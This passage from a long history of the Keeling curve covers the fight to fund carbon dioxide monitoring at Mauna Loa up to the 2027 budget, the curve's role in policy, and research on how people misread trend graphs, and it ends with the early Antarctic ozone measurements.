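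These accounts can all be true. An analyser with no full-time technician is more likely to break and to stay broken longer. The two accounts that put most weight on money come from Keeling and his institution, who had good reason to remember it that way. Still, Keeling was there, and he wrote his account only fourteen years later. Lack of money probably explains why the gap lasted as long as it did, even if a faulty part started it.

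A few missing months did little harm to the long-term trend. If the observatory had closed for good in 1964, scientists would have had six years of data and would already have known that carbon dioxide was rising and that about half of the gas from fuel was staying in the air. But by Nisbet's account, other quality-controlled records did not start until the 1970s. If someone had reopened the site in 1974, when NOAA began its own measurements there, the graph would have had a ten-year gap. A straight line across the gap would have been roughly right, but readers would have had to trust that the old and new instruments agreed.

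Stopping in 1958 would have been much worse. Scandinavian scientists were correcting their methods, and Keeling thought they would probably have had considerably better data within a year or two of 1960, but they had no money for a continuous programme at a remote station. He also argued that if Mauna Loa and the South Pole had not produced good data by 1964, the shortage of funds would have delayed such work for at least several more years. Cutting the programme would therefore have done the most damage when Keeling had the least to show for the money. Mongabay's *Scientists mark 50th Anniversary of the Keeling Curve* (2008) reports his son's view that the observatory might well have shut down in the 1960s without Keeling's persistence.

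### Why agencies disliked "routine monitoring"

A presidential advisory panel endorsed the measurements in 1965, but the endorsement secured only minimal funding for a few years. By 1970, severe cuts threatened the programme again.

Donald Pack, who ran the government's own atmospheric monitoring programme, told Weart (1991), in *Interview of Donald Pack*, that nobody really questioned whether a long series was a good idea. But few officials thought in terms of decades, and it was hard to find anyone who would commit money for thirty years. Pack himself thought that anyone who did not plan to stay for thirty years should not bother to start. Twice, he said, his laboratory had to support Keeling quietly because it could not get funds for him openly.

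Pack also had to fight for his own network of stations. The head of the agency that soon became part of NOAA rejected the plan, but a deputy, Jack Townsend, intervened after listening to Pack for an hour or more, and the plan went through in 1970. About $600,000 of the first budget came from the allocation of Joseph Smagorinsky, who led the agency's work on computer models of the atmosphere. Pack described this as a victory, but it also shows why other scientists might resist a new monitoring programme that could take money from their own research.

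The environmental movement then made such money easier to find. Officials created a budget category called "Global Monitoring of Climatic Change", and its funding doubled twice between 1971 and 1975. When cuts again threatened the Mauna Loa observatory, a unit of NOAA took over its operation in 1973. The NSF kept funding Keeling's research at Scripps through a series of grants, and he got some money from the new United Nations Environment Programme.

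The NSF's job was to pay for new discoveries, so it was a poor fit for a project with no end date. Its officials told Keeling bluntly that they would not support "routine monitoring" indefinitely. Someone once asked him to separate the basic research from the monitoring so that another agency could pay for the monitoring, but he did not reply. In 1979 a reviewer who grudgingly supported one of his proposals compared carbon dioxide monitoring to motherhood, but said it seemed "even more expensive".

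The Scripps Institution of Oceanography and Nisbet both report that Keeling also had to promise two new discoveries a year, though neither names the agency that demanded this. The demand follows from how research agencies normally choose between proposals. A panel compares what each one is likely to add in the next two or three years. By 1965 anyone could have predicted the next yearly average at Mauna Loa, usually to within 1 ppm, by adding 0.8 ppm to the last one. A proposal to spend $100,000 on confirming that prediction looks weak beside one for a new experiment.

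This comparison is flawed because it values each year of data separately. An experiment that loses its funding this year can usually go ahead later, but nobody can go back and measure the air of 1965 to the same standard. As the record grew, it also helped answer questions that nobody had thought to ask when Keeling collected the early data. In the 1970s researchers found that El Niño and the Southern Oscillation affect carbon dioxide. In 1995 and 1996 Keeling's group published evidence that land in the northern hemisphere was absorbing more carbon than expected, and that the growing season there had lengthened. Both results needed decades of consistent data, so he could not have produced them to a quota of two a year. Nisbet adds that the large swings in carbon dioxide uptake after Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991 might have looked very different against 15 years of earlier data than against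 30.

Scientists themselves were part of the problem. Nisbet, who called monitoring "science's Cinderella", observed that other researchers were slow to cite Keeling's 1960 paper, and that committees preferred to fund exciting work on models, even though the modellers knew they depended on the measurements. According to Scripps, the curve did not receive serious attention until the early 1970s, more than ten years after Suess's transfer. An official judging the programme by citations or public interest in 1963 would have had a reasonable case for ending it.

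### The case for moving the work to NOAA

The agencies also had the more practical complaint that the government was paying for two sets of carbon dioxide readings on Mauna Loa, where NOAA had been measuring the gas with its own equipment since 1974. Officials at the NSF and NOAA tried through the 1970s and 1980s to give NOAA full responsibility for measuring carbon dioxide around the world.

There were good arguments for this. NOAA already ran the observatory, and after Congress passed a National Climate Act in 1978, it also housed the new National Climate Program Office. It soon added ten stations to its network for collecting air in flasks. A weather agency has permanent staff and is used to taking the same reading every day, whereas a university laboratory depends on grants and often on one person. Keeling was a difficult person to depend on. Revelle, who admired him, said that he wanted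 to measure carbon dioxide "in his belly", and some officials saw him as a demanding know-it-all.

The NSF also had to consider the other series that scientists might ask it to fund. Suppose an agency has $10 million a year, and each year it takes on another permanent series that costs $200,000 a year. After 25 years, half of its budget goes to series it has promised never to stop, which leaves the other half for new ideas. Refusing to fund open-ended monitoring is a sensible rule for an agency in that position. But the other agencies had their own reasons for refusing, and the rule did not specify who should pay instead.

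Keeling answered the charge of duplication by arguing that NOAA's programme might one day have problems of its own, and that the measurements were important enough to justify two parallel sets at one place. This was a strong case for a second record, but not for Scripps keeping it, since another laboratory could in principle have done so. But in the 1970s no other group had Keeling's skill or his years of comparable data, and laboratories elsewhere relied on him to set the standards for their measurements.

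The Scripps Institution of Oceanography also argues that a university can seek money from many sources, which protects it when one agency changes its mind. It says good peer reviews were easier to get than steady support from agencies whose priorities kept shifting. Scripps had an obvious interest in this dispute, but the events of the next few years support its point.

### 1981

In the late 1970s Keeling found a new supporter in David Slade, an energy official who thought the greenhouse effect was a serious matter for the energy industries. Slade's office became part of the new Department of Energy, and its small budget doubled three times between 1977 and 1980. He hoped to spend $20 million to $30 million a year on greenhouse research. A worldwide network for monitoring carbon dioxide would have cost about $200,000, at most 1 per cent of that.

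By the start of 1981 the NSF had decided to stop paying for Keeling's routine measurements, and NOAA was preparing to take them over without him. He seemed to have no sponsors left. The director of Scripps appealed in person to Edward Frieman, Slade's superior at the Department of Energy, and Frieman agreed to pay. Slade and his colleagues then negotiated with NOAA, and Keeling kept control of the measurements.

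The rescue was in doubt almost immediately. Ronald Reagan became president that January, and his Secretary of Energy told people that global warming was not a real problem. The department's new leaders announced that they would sharply cut climate research and stop paying for carbon dioxide monitoring. They removed Slade from his post and forced Frieman out.

Albert Gore, then a member of the House of Representatives, organised a hearing in 1981 at which Revelle and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider testified. The hearing drew attention to the threat to the monitoring programme, and press coverage of global warming continued on and off through the year. This embarrassed the administration, which partly backed down. The Department of Energy kept paying for the monitoring, but the rest of Slade's greenhouse programme ended. Monitoring may have survived partly because it was by far the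 cheaper thing to concede. By then the curve also covered more than twenty years, so it was much easier to explain to a committee or a journalist than it would have been in 1963.

Under a compromise reached after months of negotiation, NOAA administered some of the work and the Department of Energy supplied the money. According to Scripps, one condition was a "mandated convergence" with NOAA. In 1982 a research institute funded by the electric power industry gave Keeling's group an unexpected grant because its leaders wanted to understand the greenhouse effect better.

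Accounts differ on which danger was greater. The American Institute of Physics gives most attention to the Reagan administration's cuts. Scripps calls the joint effort by the NSF, NOAA and the Department of Energy to consolidate the measurements the most serious threat Keeling ever faced. The cuts threatened his main source of funding, while consolidation would have ended his programme even if total funding had stayed the same. NOAA's own series was probably safer than either account might suggest. Pack, who had left NOAA by then but kept in touch with a colleague there, told Weart that officials mostly protected the long series through those years.

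### The 2013 appeal and the yearly cost

Keeling died in 2005, and Ralph Keeling took over a programme that was famous but still lacked secure funding. Other series did not survive. Nisbet describes how cuts to Australia's monitoring budget ended an important carbon-13 record at Cape Rama, on the coast of India. Broken series like this rarely become well known, so the Keeling curve's fame makes such projects seem more successful than they usually are.

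In 2013 the Scripps programme, which then covered 13 sites from Alaska to the South Pole, almost ran out of money again. Scientific American's *Uncertain Future for Iconic "Keeling Curve" CO2 Measurements* reported that Ralph Keeling had cut staff and was moving between grants intended for short projects. He said that things had "never been this dire before". He appealed to the public through Twitter and raised enough to pay salaries until the publicity brought in more money.

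The largest new gift came from a foundation of Wendy Schmidt and her husband Eric, the former head of Google. Babelniche's *Here's one of the most frightening charts in all of science* (2014) puts it at $500,000 over five years, against costs of about $1 million a year. The gift covered about a tenth of the budget, and Ralph Keeling still had to find the rest. In San Diego Reader's *Keepers of the curve* (May 2025), he said the programme needed $2 million to keep going.

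The published figures for the cost vary widely, partly because they cover different things:

| Date | Sum | What it covered | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1958 | about $10,000, once | keeping the measurements going after the Geophysical Year | American Institute of Physics |
| Early 1960s | about $100,000 a year | the carbon dioxide programme | American Institute of Physics |
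| Late 1970s | about $200,000 a year | a planned worldwide monitoring network | American Institute of Physics |
| 2014 | about $1 million a year | the whole Scripps programme | Babelniche |
| 2025 | $2 million | keeping the Scripps programme alive | Ralph Keeling, in San Diego Reader |

Inflation explains much of the increase. Based on US consumer prices, $100,000 in 1963 was worth roughly $770,000 in 2014. The American Institute of Physics writes that the whole struggle was over "barely $200,000" a year. That figure is plausible for the 1970s and 1980s but much too low for the programme in 2013.

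All of these sums are small for a government. $2 million is about 0.03 per cent of NOAA's total budget, which San Diego Reader estimates at $6.5 billion. But the programme's low cost has not made it safe. Nisbet points out that it is easier to get a large sum for a single project than a small one for work that has to continue for decades.

### The budgets for 2026 and 2027

The most recent threat comes from the Trump administration's budget proposals for fiscal 2026 and 2027, which would close the observatory itself and abolish the NOAA research office that runs it. The administration released the 2027 proposal in April 2026, according to Eco-Business' *Fisheries and climate research face deep cuts under Trump budget plan*. *Proposed NOAA cuts could hit Pacific weather forecasts, fisheries and coral programs* (Dandan, 2026) reports that the 2027 proposal would cut more than $1 billion from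 NOAA and end dozens of programmes.

The two parallel records Keeling argued for offer little protection here. The two teams can check each other's instruments, but they work on the same mountain and would both lose their site if the observatory closed. They could move to Maunakea, as they did after the eruption of 2022, but this would make the record less consistent. Scripps would keep its other stations as long as it could pay for them, so the world would still know that carbon dioxide was rising. The closure would harm the longest continuous series and the comparisons with 1958 that depend on it.

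Congress has so far refused to abolish the research office. The meteorologist Alan Gerard (2026), in *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents*, writes that the Senate Appropriations Committee again rejected the proposal in its draft spending bill for fiscal 2027, released in November 2026. He adds that the draft keeps funding for most of the office's programmes at or slightly above the 2026 level. The whole bill, which covers several departments and agencies, comes to about $81 billion, according to the committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*. When Gerard wrote on 14 November, six weeks into that fiscal year, the full Senate, the House and the president still had to approve the bill.

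## How the curve has been used to persuade, and how people read such graphs

By 1965 Keeling had seven years of readings, and they had reached the White House. In February President Lyndon Johnson sent Congress a message on conservation that mentioned the carbon dioxide from burning fossil fuels. In November the President's Science Advisory Committee published *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment* (1965). According to Climate Files' *1965 President's Science Advisory Committee Report on Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide*, the report covered ordinary pollution such as sewage, farm waste and contaminated soil, but also had a section on carbon dioxide. Revelle and Keeling were among the five scientists who wrote that section, according to dana1981 (2015), in *Scientists warned the US president about global warming 50 years ago today*.

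The presidential panel's report states in its introduction that pollutants have "altered on a global scale the carbon dioxide content of the air". Callendar had been arguing this since 1938, but few meteorologists had believed him. The panel could state it as fact because it had the records from Mauna Loa and the South Pole.

In the rest of its warning, the panel went beyond the measurements. It expected fuel burning to raise carbon dioxide by between 14 and 30 per cent by 2000. Bay Planning Coalition's *LBJ and Roger Revelle 1965 Special Message* (2015) calls this on target because the actual rise was 15.5 per cent. That is near the bottom of the range. From the 1965 level of about 320 ppm, the predicted increase would have brought carbon dioxide to between about 365 and 416 ppm. The level in 2000 was about 370 ppm, and it did not reach 416 until about 2021. The panel wrote that the increase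 might be enough to cause "measurable and perhaps marked changes" in climate. Weather Underground reports that the possible effects the panel listed included the melting of the Antarctic ice cap.

The report recommended special taxes on polluters in general. For carbon dioxide, though, the scientists discussed spreading reflective particles over the sea to offset the warming but did not suggest burning less fuel.

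In *Climate Change and the Clean Air Act of 1970*, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argue that such warnings circulated widely in Washington. They describe exchanges among scientists, federal agencies, White House staff under Johnson and Nixon, and members of Congress, including Senator Edmund Muskie, an architect of the Act. They were replying to a court's remark that the study of climate change was "in its infancy" when Congress passed the Act. If they are right, ignorance is a poor explanation for why the government did so little about carbon dioxide in the following decade.

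### The case for research

The Scripps Institution of Oceanography credits the curve with a key role in launching research in the 1970s on how rising carbon dioxide affects the climate. In March 1977 the US Energy Research and Development Administration brought about 75 scientists to Miami Beach for a week to discuss the carbon cycle and the consequences of more carbon dioxide, identify gaps in knowledge and recommend ways to fill them. The new Department of Energy then set up an Office of Carbon Dioxide Effects Research and Assessment. The office aimed to predict the environmental, economic, social and political harm from rising carbon dioxide "with sufficient confidence to permit policy decisions" on fossil fuels.

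Officials now accepted that carbon dioxide was rising, but they still considered the consequences uncertain. The curve had helped to prove that the subject deserved funding. But the goal did not specify how much confidence was enough, so an official could accept every reading from Mauna Loa and still put off any decision about fuel until the predictions improved.

### What doubters accepted

Scientists who saw no reason for alarm mostly accepted the measurements too. Weart cites a 1970 review by the climate expert Helmut Landsberg, who thought that if carbon dioxide kept rising at the same rate, it might at worst warm the world by 2°C over the next 400 years. Landsberg wrote that this "can hardly be called cataclysmic".

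Landsberg's estimate was compatible with both Keeling's data and the greenhouse mechanism. If the CO2 level rises by 0.9 ppm a year for 400 years, it goes from about 325 to 685 ppm, slightly more than double. Warming of 2°C would then mean about 1.9°C for each doubling, close to the couple of degrees that a computer model at Princeton had produced in 1967. The weak point was the assumption that the rate would stay the same for four centuries, since it has more than doubled since then.

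In 1972 J. S. Sawyer predicted in the journal *Nature* that the world would warm 0.6°C by 2000, about four times Landsberg's pace. Weart counts this as a correct prediction. But even Sawyer saw "no immediate cause for alarm", only a need for further study.

Hubert Lamb, the leading compiler of old climate records, had a different objection. He had found many large shifts in climate since medieval times that carbon dioxide could not explain, and temperatures in the northern hemisphere had been falling since the 1940s. Other scientists argued that smoke and sulphate particles would reflect enough sunlight to cool the planet. These arguments were reasonable in 1970, and people could accept them without doubting Keeling's measurements, because his graph showed carbon dioxide but not temperature or harm.

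A few people later disputed the history of atmospheric carbon dioxide. In 2007 Ernst-Georg Beck, a German biology teacher, claimed from old chemical readings that the level had passed 400 ppm around 1942. Even if he were right, the level would still have risen since 1958. It would also have had to fall by more than 80 ppm in the sixteen years before that, then start a smooth climb at about the time Keeling's analyser began running. Poor chemical methods are a much simpler explanation for the high readings.

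### Revelle's student

In the late 1960s Revelle showed the first years of Keeling's data to undergraduates in a course he taught at Harvard. One of the students was Albert Gore, who organised the congressional hearing of 1981 and later presented the curve in *An Inconvenient Truth*, the 2006 film of his lecture on global warming.

In the film, Gore uses the Keeling curve to show that carbon dioxide is rising. He then moves to a much longer record from air trapped in Antarctic ice and compares it with temperature over the same period. According to Scripps, the carbon dioxide level was around 200 ppm during ice ages and 280 ppm in the warm periods between them, and had reached about 378 ppm by 2005. Gore rides a mechanical lift up the side of the screen to point to where it might go next.

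Gore's argument from the ice record was weaker than his argument from the Keeling curve. A warming sea gives off carbon dioxide, so a rise in the gas can be a result of warming as well as a cause, and the fact that carbon dioxide and temperature rise and fall together doesn't show how much each affects the other. In 2007 a parent went to the High Court in London to stop the British government from distributing the film to schools. The judge found the film broadly accurate and did not criticize the Keeling curve, but held that the two graphs from the ice record did not establish what Gore claimed.

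### Round numbers

On 10 May 2013 NOAA reported that the previous day's average at Mauna Loa had passed 400 ppm for the first time, and newspapers around the world covered it. Within days the agency revised the figure to slightly below 400. The world average was still a few ppm lower and did not reach 400 until 2015.

Crossing 400 ppm made the news because people count in hundreds, not because anything special happens to the climate at that level. By Plass's estimate of 3.6°C for each doubling, going from 399 to 400 ppm causes 3.6 × log₂(400/399), or about 0.013°C, of eventual warming, about the same as the step from 398 to 399. Still, the coverage showed a wide audience that the level was rising after 55 years of measurement and more than two decades of climate diplomacy.

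In May 2025 the monthly average passed 430 ppm for the first time. Harvey (2025), in *Atmospheric CO2 buildup broke another record in May*, reported that Scripps announced the record on 5 June, while NOAA posted it on social media with a link to its data. NOAA usually issued a press release for the yearly peak but had not done so by 12.30 that afternoon. The reason is unclear, because its spokeswoman did not immediately respond to a question about it. The data stayed public, but a graph that rises a little every year gives journalists few occasions to write about it. NOAA's press release had provided one, and in 2025 Scripps's announcement still did.

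### Did the measurements lead to action?

Weart treats Keeling's record as the discovery that global warming was possible, not that it had begun. That was enough to make the curve what he calls "the primary icon of the greenhouse effect", and scientific review panels and science journalists cited it widely.

In *Behind the Curve*, the historian Joshua Howe (2014) asks why so much knowledge led to so little action. He argues that the nature of the problem made scientists its main spokespeople, and that they developed a "science first" form of advocacy, which produced more and better science but no meaningful political results. Because this advocacy based the case for action on the science being sound, opponents could stall action by attacking the science. The Publishers Weekly review of the book quotes Howe's phrase for the belief behind this strategy, the "forcing function of knowledge",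 and describes how manufactured doubt sent the question back for endless further research.

The world's yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels more than tripled between 1965 and 2025, which supports his account. The Department of Energy's goal, which made better prediction a condition for any decision, also fits it well. By 1970 many doubters had already accepted that carbon dioxide levels were rising, so further years of the same graph gave them little reason to change their minds.

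Rising emissions cannot show that the curve had no effect, because nobody knows what emissions would have been without it. Much of the growth came from industrialising countries that had strong reasons to burn coal regardless of the curve. Howe's case is good evidence that measurement was not enough, but weaker evidence that another kind of advocacy would have done better, particularly in the 1960s and 1970s, when few people outside science were interested in carbon dioxide.

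### Which way is the graph going?

The curve could persuade only people who read it correctly. Psychologists have tested how people read similar graphs, but most of their experiments used temperature, ice or invented numbers instead of the Mauna Loa data.

In *Popular Consensus* (2011), Stephan Lewandowsky tested a claim by some public figures that global warming had stopped in 1998. That year was unusually hot, so a line drawn from it to a cooler later year could look flat. He asked 200 people to extrapolate a graph of global temperature data, which was labelled as share prices for some of them to remove any connection with climate. People judged the trend to be rising under both labels, regardless of their views on global warming. This result supports showing people a long series, even a noisy one.

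The share-price experiment is a single study, though, and related work has not held up well. In 2015 Ballard and Lewandowsky reported that people respond differently when a graph presents the timing of a climate outcome, rather than the outcome itself, as uncertain. *Does 'When' really feel more certain than 'If'?* reports two failed attempts to replicate this and lists weaknesses in the original study. The original researchers had dropped everyone who failed any of four attention checks, which probably left them with unusually careful readers, and one group had read an introduction of about 270 words while the other read about 120. The failed replications do not directly count against the share-price experiment, which tested something else, but they show how easily small details of presentation can produce a result in this field.

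A larger experiment found that politics did affect how people read a graph. Guilbeault, Becker and Centola (2018), in *Social Learning and Partisan Bias in the Interpretation of Climate Trends*, recruited 2,400 Americans online, half liberal and half conservative. Participants saw a NASA graph of Arctic sea ice and forecast the amount of ice in 2025. They could earn up to $2.50 for accuracy. The ice had been shrinking for decades, but the graph turned upwards at its last point (Inverse, *Misinterpretation of Climate Data Comes Down to Political Loyalty*). The researchers counted a forecast as getting the trend right if it was below that point.

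In the main experiment and a follow-up combined, 74.1 per cent of liberals got the trend right on their first try, compared with 60.6 per cent of conservatives. The figures were almost the same in the follow-up alone, which the same team ran with 367 people, at 74.8 and 59.2 per cent. The task was a forecast, so someone could see that the ice had shrunk and still answer wrongly because they expected it to recover.

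The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. If Lewandowsky's 200 participants had been split evenly between two political camps and had taken the sea-ice test, a gap of 13.5 points would have been only about twice its standard error, so an experiment of that size would miss it nearly half the time. The sea-ice graph also differed in ending with an upturn, which readers who wanted to see a recovery could take as evidence of one.

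The Keeling curve offers no convenient starting year to anyone who wants to argue that carbon dioxide has stopped rising. It falls every summer, but it has done so every year since 1958 and has always come back higher, so the fall looks seasonal. On this evidence, a smooth curve has an advantage over temperature or ice records, in which a few unusual years can suggest the wrong trend.

Seeing other people's answers also affected how participants read the graph. Participants could revise their forecast twice. Conservatives who did so alone improved by only about 3 percentage points. Others saw the average answer of four people in a mixed group of liberals and conservatives, without knowing anyone's politics. By the last round, 88.3 per cent of the conservatives in these groups forecast the right trend, compared with 71.3 per cent in all-conservative groups. People learned less from each other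 when the researchers showed the two parties' logos on the screen or revealed the other participants' politics. A party logo has nothing to do with sea ice, so it seems that a graph can become less persuasive just because of what appears next to it.

In *Motivated Attention in Climate Change Perception and Action*, Luo and Zhao (2019) studied where people look on a graph of global temperature. They found biases in attention among students, and again in a second experiment with data from 177 Americans recruited online. If readers look at different parts of the same line, they may disagree about the trend before they begin to reason about it.

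### How fast is it going?

People are good at extending a straight line. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people on scatterplots with straight or exponential trends, varying the noise, the scale of the vertical axis and whether people answered by pointing or by giving a number. Their extrapolations of straight trends were precise and largely unbiased.

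Exponential growth is much harder. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) asked people to continue exponential series by intuition and found large underestimates. Wagenaar and Timmers describe the pattern in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*. If a quantity grows as

y = e^(bx),

then it multiplies by e^b at every step. People continued the series as if it multiplied by

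α × e^(βb),

where α was about 1 and β was usually below 0.2. Suppose that something doubles every year. Someone with an α of 1 and a β of 0.2 continues it as if it grew by about 15 per cent a year. After five years the real quantity is 32 times its starting value, and the guess is only twice.

Wagenaar and Timmers found that more data points did not improve these extrapolations, which suggests that a longer record will not by itself make people grasp where an exponential trend leads. A different presentation may help more. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar (1977) inverted the series, so that people saw a quantity that shrank from 1971 to 1975 instead of one that grew. People had to predict its value in 1980 or the date when it would reach a certain level, and the underestimation was smaller. A country could, for example, report land per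 person instead of people per square kilometre.

The Keeling curve is nearly straight over ten or twenty years, so people should extend it about right over such periods. Over half a century, it bends upward enough that a straight line falls well below it. From the start of 1959 to the start of 1978, carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa rose by an average of 0.99 ppm a year. Extending that rate from the May 1959 peak gives about 385 ppm for May 2026. The actual level was about 432 ppm, so the straight line misses about two fifths of the rise. Even Landsberg, a professional, made the same kind of error over a longer period.

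Explanation can reduce the problem. In March 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic, Lammers and colleagues ran three online experiments in the United States. Participants saw the spread of the virus in "largely linear terms", according to the summary in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*. In the second experiment, described in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, some participants first read a short reminder that cases were doubling every three days and that many people forget this. Their estimates followed the true curve more closely than other participants' did, and the reminder also increased support for social distancing. But explaining a trend could have a much smaller effect on support for climate policy, because the virus threatened people within weeks and carbon dioxide does not double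 every three days.

### Levels and flows

The Keeling curve shows the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, which is a stock, like the water in a bathtub. Emissions are the water coming from the tap, and the oceans and plants that take up the gas are the drain. The water rises as long as more comes in than goes out, so carbon dioxide can keep rising even while emissions slowly fall.

Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007), in *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, tested whether people understand how emissions and removal determine the level of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. Surveys had shown that most Americans thought climate change was a serious risk but believed deep cuts in emissions could wait until there was more evidence of harm. The participants were graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who should find such a problem easier than most people.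 Most of them believed that the level of greenhouse gases could stop rising while emissions stayed above removal, which is like believing that a bathtub that fills faster than it drains will never overflow.

To see the effect of this error, suppose the world emits enough carbon dioxide to raise its level in the air by 5 ppm a year, but oceans and plants remove half of it. The level then rises by 2.5 ppm a year. If the world cuts emissions by a quarter, to 3.75 ppm, and removal does not change, the level still rises by 1.25 ppm a year. Stopping the rise would require cutting emissions by half. Even this is optimistic, because the oceans and plants would gradually take up less once the level stopped rising.

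The mistake behind this is assuming that the stock follows the same shape as the inflow, which Dutt and Gonzalez (2011) call a correlation heuristic. Someone who reasons this way and hears that emissions have levelled off will expect the Keeling curve to level off too, when it would actually keep climbing at roughly the same rate. During the first year of the pandemic, fossil fuel emissions fell by about 5 per cent, a huge drop by historical standards. On the figures above, that amounts to 0.25 ppm, which is less than the normal year-to-year variation in the rise and can't be seen on the graph.

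People also misjudge the drain. Rachel Dryden, Morgan and colleagues (2018), in *Public Perceptions of How Long Air Pollution and Carbon Dioxide Remain*, surveyed 119 people in a Pennsylvania county by post and 1,013 Americans online. Both groups thought that ordinary air pollution and carbon dioxide stay in the air for about the same time, a few decades. Most air pollution is gone within hours or days, whereas added carbon dioxide lasts for hundreds of years. (Revelle and Suess's ten years applied to a single molecule. The sea gives back nearly as many as it takes, so the extra amount lasts far longer.)

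These results count against relying on the curve alone. It doesn't show how fast carbon dioxide is being emitted or removed, so a viewer can read the level correctly and still be badly wrong about what it would take to stop the rise. The mistake also makes delay look safer than it is, because watching the graph and acting once the harm became obvious would be fairly sensible if the gas cleared in a few decades.

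### The frozen lake

A smooth curve may also be dull. Grace Liu, Jake Snell, Thomas Griffiths and Rachit Dubey published an experiment on this in *Nature Human Behaviour* in April 2025. They describe its origins in *Informing the Boiling Frog*. As an undergraduate at Princeton, Liu had found that a local lake no longer froze reliably and that residents missed the skating. The team wondered whether a yes-or-no record, such as whether a lake froze each winter, would affect people more than slowly rising temperatures.

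SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump* describes an experiment in which researchers told 766 Americans about an invented town with cold winters and a tradition of skating on its lake. Half saw a graph of the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and half saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen each winter. The researchers had matched the strength of the trend in the two graphs. On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the temperature graph rated the impact of climate change on the town at 6.6 on average, and people who saw the lake graph rated it at 7.5. The lake group also thought the temperature had risen more than the temperature group did, although they had seen no temperatures.

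The same team replicated the experiment with real data from five lakes and 235 participants, and the averages were 6.7 and 7.8. This comparison was less clean, because people who saw the lake data also read about the decline of skating and ice fishing (Hewitt, 2025, *How to break through climate apathy*). Some of the difference may therefore be a reaction to the loss of something people enjoy.

In the third experiment, the researchers looked for a cause by asking 392 people whether there was a point at which the pattern clearly changed. Of those who saw the lake data, 73 per cent thought so, compared with 56 per cent of those who saw temperatures. The lake group also agreed more on the year. But the trend was gradual, so the graph that made the stronger impression also left more people wrongly believing that there had been a sudden change.

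This is the clearest result against a smooth curve, but it is limited. The difference was about one point in ten, and the researchers measured how serious people thought the impact was but did not test whether they would act on it. The lake graph also combines two advantages, a yes-or-no format and a subject people care about. Carbon dioxide is invisible, and people don't lose a favorite activity when it reaches a particular level, such as 432 ppm.

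The coverage of 400 ppm treated the Keeling curve in a similar way. A graph showing only whether each May's average was above 400 ppm would show "no" for every year up to 2013 and "yes" from 2014 on. Readers would see a sudden change but not the rise of more than 80 ppm that came before it. Physics sets the threshold for a lake to freeze, but somebody has to choose one for carbon dioxide, and a critic can fairly ask why it should be 400 and not 390.

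## Two other measured trends: Antarctic ozone and world population

The Keeling curve is a single record, and its history may depend a lot on the particular problem of carbon dioxide. Two other trends from the same decades turned out very differently. The British record of ozone over Antarctica also began with the International Geophysical Year, and governments banned the chemicals responsible for the ozone's decline. The figures for world population were also reliable, but the most famous forecast based on them was badly wrong.

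### Ozone: a mechanism without a measured loss

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it is in the stratosphere, the layer of air that starts about 10 km up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. Industry used gases called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because they hardly react with anything. For the same reason, nothing in the lower air breaks them down.

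In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out what must happen to these gases. They drift upwards until, at 20 to 40 km, strong ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom. Two reactions follow:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can destroy another ozone molecule. This continues until the chlorine reacts with something else, such as methane, but other reactions can later release it again.

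Molina and Rowland also estimated how far the gases would build up. The air already held about five years' worth of production, and they calculated that a molecule would last 40 to 150 years. If emissions stay constant, the amount in the air levels off at the yearly emissions multiplied by the lifetime. That is 40 to 150 years' worth of production, or 8 to 30 times the amount in 1974, though they gave the range as 10 to 30. Waiting for a measured loss would be risky because, as they noted, CFCs take so long to rise that any damage would keep getting worse for some time after people first noticed it.

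Bhartia and McPeters (2018), who both worked on NASA's satellite measurements, recall in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that scientists expected total ozone to fall by only about 1 per cent a decade. Even a well-calibrated instrument on the ground measured ozone only to within a few per cent, so nobody expected to detect the loss for at least a decade. The United States nevertheless banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (2021) treats the later international phase-out as a similar case of "better-safe-than-sorry".

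### The October readings at Halley Bay

The British Antarctic Survey has measured ozone at Halley Bay, on the Antarctic coast, since the Geophysical Year. The instrument compares two wavelengths of sunlight, one that ozone absorbs strongly and one that it absorbs weakly. A typical reading of 300 Dobson units (DU) means all the ozone overhead would form a layer 3 mm thick if brought down to ground level. In *Back to Basics*, Shanklin explains that such stations were set up in the hope of improving weather forecasts, an idea he calls "a blind alley".

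Like Keeling's group, the British team had to correct its own record. In *Ozone measurements at British Antarctic Survey stations*, Farman (1977) reported inconsistencies in the constants used for different instruments and recalculated the series. Jonathan Shanklin, who joined the Survey that year, later compared new readings with those from twenty years earlier. According to UKRI's *Meet the scientist who discovered the hole in the ozone layer*, he expected them to match, which would have reassured a public worried about spray cans and Concorde, but the readings differed.

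In May 1985, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin published their results in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*. They noted that models predicted little change in ozone for at least another decade, but that spring values in Antarctica had already fallen considerably. The October average was about 300 DU from 1957 to 1972 and first fell below 200 DU in 1983. The team put very generous bounds of 30 DU either way on possible corrections, far less than the fall. It had changed instruments in January 1982, but both instruments showed October values well below those for March, which had never happened in the data up to 1973.

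The loss continued to grow. Provisional monthly averages from the British Antarctic Survey (1997) show how strongly it was concentrated in the southern spring:

| Month | 1957–72 (DU) | 1995–96 (DU) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | 295 | 219 | −26% |
| September | 285 | 160 | −44% |
| October | 300 | 129 | −57% |
| November | 355 | 163 | −54% |
| December | 350 | 253 | −28% |
| January | 320 | 263 | −18% |
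| February | 300 | 248 | −17% |
| March | 295 | 247 | −16% |
| April | 285 | 224 | −21% |

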